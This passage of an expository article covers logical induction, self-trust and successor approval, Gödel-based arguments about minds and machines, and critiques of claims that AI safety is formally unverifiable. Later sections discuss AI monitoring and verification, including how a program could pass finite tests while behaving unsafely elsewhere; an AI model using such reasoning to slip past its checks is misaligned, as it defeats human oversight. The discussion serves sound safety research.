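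3. Any weighted average of two members of F(Pr) is also a member, since an average of 1 and 1 is 1.
4. If functions Pr₁, Pr₂, … converge to Pr, and members of F(Pr₁), F(Pr₂), … converge to Pr′, then Pr′ belongs to F(Pr). The reason is that if Pr(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Prₖ(φ) for all large k. This step would fail for exact values.
5. Kakutani's theorem then gives a Pr that belongs to F(Pr) and so describes itself correctly.

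The proof gives no algorithm for finding Pr. If T contains basic arithmetic, no program can compute a coherent Pr to any desired precision. With such a program, one could go through all sentences and add each one or its negation to T, always keeping the probability of everything added so far above zero. This would produce a complete, consistent system whose theorems a program could decide, which is impossible. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* instead describes a distribution that a program can approximate ever more closely, though the program cannot compute how close it is.

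The margin also has a drawback. For the sentence G above, the condition forces Pr(G) = 1, so Pr assigns probability 1 to "Pr(G) is below 1" and to "Pr(G) is above 1 − ε" for every ε > 0. These statements can all hold together only if 1 − Pr(G) is infinitely small, which requires nonstandard numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every such Pr assigns probability zero to the natural numbers being just 0, 1, 2 and so on.

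Pr also cannot give probability 1 to the claim that Pr is coherent and satisfies the condition. T can prove that this claim implies Pr(G) = 1, so "Pr(G) = 1" would have probability 1 too. But that sentence refutes G, which already has probability 1, and a coherent Pr cannot give both probability 1. The argument resembles the proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Prices for sentences

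A reasoner with coherent probabilities has nothing to learn by calculation. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, this follows from T's axioms, so the reasoner is already certain of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm whose probabilities become coherent only in the limit. The algorithm learns to give each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about 10% until it has computed that digit, provided that no efficient method predicts such digits.

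The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, and P(n, φ) is its price on day n. A separate program lists theorems of T. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. It must produce its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

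T neither proves nor disproves some sentences, so the value of a trader's shares must be defined without waiting for a proof. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, consistently with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes every theorem listed by then true. A trader exploits the market if the value of its cash and shares, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

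If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share every day. Once the theorem appeared on the list, each new purchase would bring a profit of 50 cents. Traders can also profit from sentences that T never proves or refutes. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and shares of φ and ψ cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

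Garrabrant and colleagues compute unexploitable prices as follows.

1. List all the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit.
2. For each trader k and each whole number b, make a version of the trader that scales down its trades so that it never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. Combine all these versions into one firm, giving each the weight 2^−(k+b). The firm can never lose more than $2 in total, so if any trader exploited the market, the firm would too.
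4. On day n, find prices at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world. Its total gain then stays below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of each sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm tries rational prices one after another until it finds some that are close enough to these.

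### The price of consistency

In what follows, T is consistent and can describe every computable function. Call a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … efficient if a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. If every φₙ is a theorem of T, then P(n, φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. It follows that for every computable function f,

P(n, "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols") tends to 1.

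Let T be PA and let f(n) be 2^(2^n). The sentence for day 10 covers proofs with more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each sentence is short because it contains the definition of f, not the value f(n). PA proves each one, but the proof may appear on the list long after day n.

Suppose the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the sentence appeared on the list, and start again. It would gain at least a cent each time and never have more than one unsettled share, so it would exploit the market. (To keep its orders continuous, it would buy only a fraction of a share when the price was just under 99 cents.) The same argument works for any other price below $1.

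The price of Con(PA) itself also converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. But its limit is strictly between 0 and 1. If it were 1, the price of ¬Con(PA) would tend to 0. A trader could then buy one share of ¬Con(PA) for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, and so on, accumulating an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in total. PA never refutes ¬Con(PA), so on every day some plausible world makes all these shares worth $1 each, and the trader would exploit the market. PA doesn't refute Con(PA) either, so the same argument shows that the limit is not 0.

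For any fixed length m, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "PA has no contradiction with at most m symbols" tends to 1. Its limiting probability for Con(PA) is lower because it also reflects extensions of PA in which a nonstandard number codes a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable reasoner can always become certain of a general statement when it becomes certain of every instance, if its limiting beliefs must also be at least weakly coherent and never rule out a sentence that T leaves open.

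Since the probability that a logical inductor for PA assigns to Con(PA) doesn't tend to zero, one can also condition on Con(PA). Dividing the probability of "φ and Con(PA)" by the probability of Con(PA) gives the probability that a logical inductor for PA + Con(PA) assigns to φ.

This confidence in T's consistency cannot reassure anyone who doubts it. If T were inconsistent, the list would eventually contain a contradiction, and no world would be plausible from then on. No trader could exploit the market, so any prices would meet the criterion. An inductor for PA gives better evidence about other systems. If ZFC is consistent, the price of "ZFC has no contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1. If ZFC is inconsistent, the price of "ZFC is inconsistent" tends to 1, assuming that PA is consistent.

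### Prices of statements about prices

T can describe the program that sets the prices, so there are also shares in sentences about prices. Let φₙ be an efficient sequence, let aₙ and bₙ be probabilities that may depend continuously on the prices so far, and let δₙ be an efficient sequence of positive margins that tends to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also tending to 0, such that for every n:

- if aₙ + δₙ < P(n, φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then P(n, "aₙ < P(n, φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ
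- if P(n, φₙ) is not between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, then P(n, "aₙ < P(n, φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

This is close to the 2013 condition, but for prices that a program can compute. It handles liar sentences similarly. If χₙ is equivalent to "P(n, χₙ) < 0.8", the price of χₙ on day n tends to 0.8 as n grows, because traders would buy at a noticeably lower price and sell at a higher one.

The liar sentence also shows why the proof of Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to prices. That proof uses a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ. If we replace □ψ with "the price of ψ today is above 0.8" and let φ be 0 = 1, then ψ is equivalent to "the price of ψ today is at most 0.8". The price of ψ settles near 0.8, while the price of 0 = 1 still tends to 0.

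For beliefs about the future, let f(n) be a later day than n that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). If X is a quantity between 0 and 1, its expected value E(n, X) is the average of the prices on day n of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n−1)/n". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

P(n, φₙ) − E(n, P(f(n), φₙ)) tends to 0.

Today's price is therefore close to the expected later price, so the inductor doesn't expect to change its mind in any particular direction.

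The self-trust theorem concerns a later price above some threshold pₙ, which may depend continuously on the prices so far. Let sₙ be 0 if P(f(n), φₙ) is at most pₙ, let it be 1 if this price is at least pₙ + δₙ, and let it rise steadily from 0 to 1 in between. Here δₙ can be any efficient sequence of positive numbers. Let [φₙ] be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then for every ε > 0 and all large enough n,

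E(n, [φₙ] · sₙ) ≥ pₙ · E(n, sₙ) − ε.

Dividing by E(n, sₙ) gives roughly the statement at the beginning of the section: φₙ is worth at least about 95 cents now, conditional on its price later exceeding 95 cents, even if its current price is low. The division makes sense only if E(n, sₙ) does not tend to 0, so the theorem guarantees little about changes of mind that seem extremely unlikely.

The theorem requires a gradual threshold because it would be false with a sharp threshold at 0.5. Let φₙ be equivalent to "P(f(n), φₙ) < 0.5". If the later price, P(f(n), φₙ), is 0.5 or more, then φₙ is false, so the later price should not be trusted in that case.

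### Guarantees only in the limit

These theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day. One could set every price on day 23 to zero and the sequence of prices would still be a logical inductor. A price of 99 cents therefore does not prove that a sentence is true.

One also cannot compute how long one has to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence φ and each ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. To find out whether T proves φ, one could search for a proof and, at the same time, for an ε and a day, later than the one computed for that ε, on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would always end, so this procedure would decide which sentences are theorems of T, which is impossible.

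The algorithm is far too slow to use. Each day it searches through possible prices for all the sentences in the firm's orders, and checks each candidate against every combination of truth values. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a given task needs. The algorithm also cannot focus on a question that someone wants answered. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal that might inspire practical methods.

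### Approving a successor

The Löbian obstacle concerns agents that must prove an action safe. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not prove that such agents would approve their successors.

Logical induction gives a positive result in a simple case. Suppose an agent can choose option A or B now, or leave the choice to a successor that runs the same inductor until day f(n). Let X and Y be the values of A and B. The successor chooses A with a weight w that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as its estimate of X comes to exceed its estimate of Y. Another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues states that

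E(n, X · w) − E(n, E(f(n), X) · w) tends to 0,

and the same holds for Y with the weight 1 − w. The agent can therefore value the successor's choice by using the successor's own estimates. By those estimates, the choice is at least about as good as either option. The agent expects the later estimates of X and Y to be close to its current ones. So it expects the successor to do about as well as the better of A and B, or better, without knowing which option the successor will choose.

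This successor is only the same reasoner with more time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the harder problem of building a successor that is more intelligent than its maker but still trustworthy. The argument also assumes that both options have well-defined values whichever one the successor chooses. If the successor is a deterministic program, it chooses only one, and T may be able to refute the statement that it chooses the other. Garrabrant and colleagues do not guarantee that prices conditional on a refutable statement are reasonable.

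*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* lists conditions under which an expected-utility maximiser would approve successors like itself. A logical inductor meets some of them in the limit, but the post warns that its proof may have serious problems. Demski and colleagues' theorem about UDT 1.0 assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* identifies four uses of this assumption in the proof and replaces them with a single condition on an inductor.

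*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that revises its estimate of a quantity in response to arguments that fall short of proof. Such a program would trust itself if it raised its estimate of a quantity X after seeing an argument that there is a good argument that X is large, even if no one had found that good argument yet. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, but testing the idea would require a much clearer account of how the program works.

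## Arguments from these theorems to conclusions about machines

Some philosophers have used Gödel's theorems to argue that human minds are not machines. More recently, AI researchers have used related theorems to argue that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. The theorems are correct, but most of these arguments need a further step that the theorems don't support.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

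The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows.

1. A machine follows fixed rules, so the arithmetical sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. A human can see that G is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the human mind.

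Lucas allowed that machines might be far better than people at most arithmetic, so machine proofs of hard theorems do not refute his argument. He needs only one sentence for each machine, its Gödel sentence G. Adding G as an axiom, or even adding a rule that keeps generating Gödel sentences, produces a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Turing had objected that a human can defeat only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas replied that this is enough, because his opponent has to name a single machine that can do everything a mind can.

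The gap is in step 3. Gödel's proof shows that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To know that G is true, a human must also know that the system is consistent. Lucas recognised this difficulty and wrote that one can only examine a machine and see whether it appears consistent. People have good reasons to think that PA is consistent, but the argument works only if they can know this about every consistent machine. A machine that matched all of human mathematics might have a program too complicated for anyone to judge whether it is consistent.

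Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, presents a result from Stanisław Krajewski that shows why this check is necessary. A program can write down a Gödel sentence for any system that extends PA. Suppose you accepted all of these sentences without checking which systems are consistent. A program could list them, so adding them to PA gives a new formal system. The new system's own Gödel sentence is among those you accepted, so it is an axiom. A consistent system can't prove its own Gödel sentence, so the new system would be inconsistent, and so would your beliefs. A program can't pick out the consistent systems first, because consistency is undecidable.

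The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains two arguments, and Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), finds the second more interesting and novel. In the second argument, you suppose that you are a particular machine F. If you know that your reasoning is sound, you can conclude that F is sound, and that F with the added axiom "I am F" is sound too. You can then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true, but the system, which now describes your reasoning, cannot prove that sentence.

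### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in 1951, which Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, examines in detail. At least one of these statements is true:

- No machine can produce exactly the mathematics that an idealised human mind can prove.
- There are mathematical truths that even an idealised human mind cannot prove.

The idealised mind has none of the limitations and defects of actual minds, and it proves only true sentences. Suppose the first statement is false, so some machine produces exactly the arithmetical sentences that the mind can prove. No program can list exactly the truths of arithmetic, so some true sentence is missing from the machine's output. The mind can't prove that sentence, nor can it prove its negation, because the negation is false. The second statement is then true.

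Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed the first statement and rejected the second, but did not think he could prove either view. He also thought that both statements count against materialism. The first suggested to him that the mind is more than the brain, which has finitely many neurons. The second suggested to him that mathematics is not a human creation, since creators would know everything about what they create. The disjunction doesn't prove these further philosophical claims. It also doesn't apply directly to actual mathematicians, who make mistakes and die. Koellner is sceptical of the terms of the debate, but accepts them to see what follows.

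### Can a machine know that it is a machine?

The logician William Reinhardt asked how much a machine could know about itself. His framework, epistemic arithmetic, adds a symbol K to PA, where Kφ means that some idealised knower knows φ. The axioms state that:

- the knower knows every logical truth
- if it knows φ and knows φ → ψ, it knows ψ
- if it knows φ, then φ is true
- if it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.

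The knower also knows all these axioms and the axioms of PA. In particular, it knows that whatever it knows is true. Reinhardt considered three hypotheses:

- The knower is a machine.
- The knower knows that it is some machine.
- There is a particular machine that the knower knows itself to be.

Reinhardt proved that the axioms of epistemic arithmetic are consistent with the claim that some program outputs exactly what an idealized knower knows, but not with the claim that the knower knows which program does this. To see why the second claim fails, suppose the knower knows that its knowledge is exactly the output of program e. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "e never outputs G". If e output G, the knower would know G, so G would be true and e would never output it. Therefore e never outputs G, and G is true. The knower can follow this argument, so it knows G. But then e must output G, which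 is a contradiction.

1. The knower can reason that if e outputs G, then it knows G, so G is true, and e never outputs G.
2. It concludes that e never outputs G. This is equivalent to G, so it knows G.
3. Since it knows G, e outputs G, and G is false. But the knower knows only truths, which is a contradiction.

Reinhardt conjectured that the second hypothesis is consistent, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. A machine can thus know that it is truthful and that it is a machine, but not which machine it is. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, even though the knower accepts Kφ → φ for every φ. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the diagonal lemma, which applies only to arithmetical formulas, and K is not one. The knower could replace K with an arithmetical formula only if it knew its own program.

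In Carlson's proof, the knower knows exactly what follows from the axioms, including the statement that it is a machine. A program can list these consequences, so the knower really is a machine. The hard part is proving that everything it knows is true. Alexander (2013) explains in *Fast-collapsing theories* that Carlson divided knowledge into stages numbered by ordinals and used induction up to ε₀·ω. At stages that are multiples of ε₀, moving to the next multiple adds no knowledge about earlier stages, so the stages can be merged into a single notion of knowledge.

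Alexander proves a weaker version with induction only up to ω·ω. The knower still knows that it is truthful, but this version drops the axiom that it knows what it knows, and the knower knows only a restricted form of the rule about drawing conclusions.

Step 1 of the proof against the third hypothesis relies on the knower knowing both that its program is e and that what it knows is true. Carlson's machine lacks the first piece of knowledge, and the machine in *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) lacks the second. For each number n, Alexander writes a set of axioms that includes "my knowledge is the output of program n". A program can list the consequences of each set. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, for some n, program n lists the consequences of the set that mentions it. The machine with this program knows which program it is and knows only truths, but it does not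 know that it knows only truths.

In an ordering of machines with no infinite descending chain, each machine can also know the exact programs of those below it and know that they are truthful. If there is an infinite descending chain, this is impossible if the machines must also know some basic facts about ordinals. The Löbian obstacle puts a similar limit on chains of successors.

Carlson's and Reinhardt's results show that Lucas's conclusion does not follow from the axioms of epistemic arithmetic, even with a truth predicate added. Koellner thinks these axioms cover everything that defenders of such arguments assume. Gödel's disjunction, by contrast, is provable in this framework. Penrose's second argument needs a notion of truth that also applies to sentences about truth. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) studies this argument in a system called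 DTK, which also proves the disjunction. According to Cheng, Penrose's argument fails in DTK, which neither proves nor refutes either half of the disjunction for arithmetical statements.

### Rice's theorem and AI safety

In this example, a program is safe if it never outputs the number 7. For any program p and input w, we could write a new program that runs p on w, discards any output and then outputs 7. The new program is safe exactly when p never halts on w. A test that could always tell whether a program is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

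Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Rice's theorem excludes a single test that works for all programs, but it does not exclude a proof about a particular program designed to make such a proof possible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses the theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify a system general enough to run arbitrary programs. But a system can be built to run any program it is given and output 8 whenever that program would output 7. This system can carry out essentially any computation, yet a short proof shows that it never outputs 7.

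The same filter shows that requiring a proof of safety need not exclude any safe behaviour. If a program is safe, adding the filter does not change what it does, and the filtered program is provably safe. This requires a safety condition that a program can check for each output. Nobody knows how to write such a condition for "does no serious harm", but that difficulty does not come from Rice's theorem.

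*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo et al., 2025) replies to the undecidability argument. As Gumbau Mezquita describes it, the paper proposes that designers restrict AI systems to finite configurations that always halt, so that one could in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking every case may take far too long. He also cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no program can list all the logical formulas that hold in every finite structure. So no algorithm can decide, for every safety condition, whether it holds on all finite hardware.

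The first objection is serious for large systems, but Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that it concerns the worst case. The second objection has the same limitation as the argument from Rice's theorem. Designers have one safety condition in mind, and a proof by induction on the size of the hardware may cover all sizes at once.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code, using these definitions:

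- A safety property is a set of behaviours, and a program is safe if its behaviour belongs to the set.
- A transition operator is a computable function that turns every program into its next version. Programs that behave alike must have next versions that behave alike.
- The operator is disruptive if some safe program has an unsafe next version. In addition, the program that never outputs anything must be unsafe and have an unsafe next version.

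He proves that if the operator is disruptive, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its next version have the same safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because having the same status as the next version is a property of a program's behaviour. The program without output has this property, and a safe program with an unsafe next version lacks it.

He then concludes that even when we know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. His own example of a disruptive operator shows that this doesn't follow. There, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and its next version keeps the old answer on input 0 but runs forever on all other inputs. No next version is ever safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct. The only undecidable question is whether the original program was safe.

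The conclusion is true for other operators. Let a program be safe if it halts on every input and never outputs 7, and let each new version add 1 to every output of the old one. A safe program has an unsafe next version exactly when it outputs 6 on some input. No algorithm can decide this for every safe program, because a safe program can be written to output 6 on input n if and only if some other program halts within n steps.

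Gumbau Mezquita also claims that safety can have a lasting certificate only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing. The operator that adds 1 to a program's output is a counterexample. If the first program outputs 8 on every input, the next version outputs 9 on every input, the one after that outputs 10, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing and the operator is disruptive, but PA easily proves that every version is safe.

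Designers can also choose the operator, for example by letting a system change everything except a filter on its outputs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system with a limited set of permitted changes, but he thinks limiting the changes gives up some capacity for self-improvement. He also grants that his results do not show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

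He also argues that having AI systems supervise each other leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor able to check a general system must itself be general and so needs a supervisor too. But a small kernel can check proofs from AI systems far more capable than it is, so the regress can end with a checker simple enough for people to examine, although they still have to trust its logic.

His argument about testing is more convincing. Suppose a verifier looks only at how a program behaves on finitely many inputs, and approves it if it behaves well on all of them. The verifier would also approve an unsafe program that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on the rest. A system that changes over time could pass a larger set of tests at every stage and never be safe. The argument applies to any verifier that ignores the code, but not to one that proves things about the code, because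 such a proof can cover every input.

### Chaitin's theorem and policy compliance

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers single decisions of an AI system. A string x records the input, the system's output and a policy, such as a minimum stopping distance for a car. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for every sound system T and all large enough n, T proves no sentence of the form

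P(x) and K(x) > n.

This is true, but the proof does not depend on what P(x) means. By Chaitin's theorem, T cannot prove "K(x) > n" for large n, so it cannot prove any conjunction that includes that sentence. The result would be the same if P(x) were "x violates the policy".

Hasan then draws a corollary about compliance alone, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This does not follow, because T can prove any property of a complex string that a program can check, including compliance. Suppose a policy requires a car to stay at least two metres from every obstacle, and x contains thousands of distances with random measurement errors. T can prove that every distance is at least two metres, even though it probably can't prove that x is complex.

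Some policies cannot be checked in this way, such as one that requires a program written by the AI system to run forever. No sound system can prove every true case of compliance with such a policy, but this follows from the halting problem, and some of the unprovable cases may be simple.

Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This design is reasonable, but it conflicts with the corollary. Hasan defines verification as the existence of a proof that T's checker accepts. If T had no proof of compliance for some case, the AI system could not attach one.

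### From all cases to one case

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a similar leap from limits on prediction. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so accurate prediction is possible only for a limited time. Ganguly argues that a reasoner cannot compute this limit for arbitrary environments, and suggests that this helps explain why self-verification "inevitably" degrades in AI systems. But a reasoner might still find the limit for a particular environment, and much self-verification doesn't involve predicting chaotic systems.

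Rice's theorem implies that for every test, there is a program on which that test fails. Another error in the safety arguments is to conclude from this that there is a program on which every test fails. No such program exists, because for any single program, either the test that always answers "safe" or the test that always answers "unsafe" is right.

A given system may be unable to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the safety of a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and outputs 7 if it finds one. Showing this requires an argument that links the program's safety to the consistency of ZF. A program's power or complexity is not enough to show that its safety is unprovable.

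These theorems do imply that nobody can build a checker that takes any AI system and always correctly reports whether it is safe. A checker that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones. Developers who want a proof of safety therefore can't rely on a general-purpose checker to find one for a finished system, but they can design the system so that a proof exists, as Candle's developers did with their proof checker. A system trained without this aim may have no proof of safety, or may have one that nobody can find.
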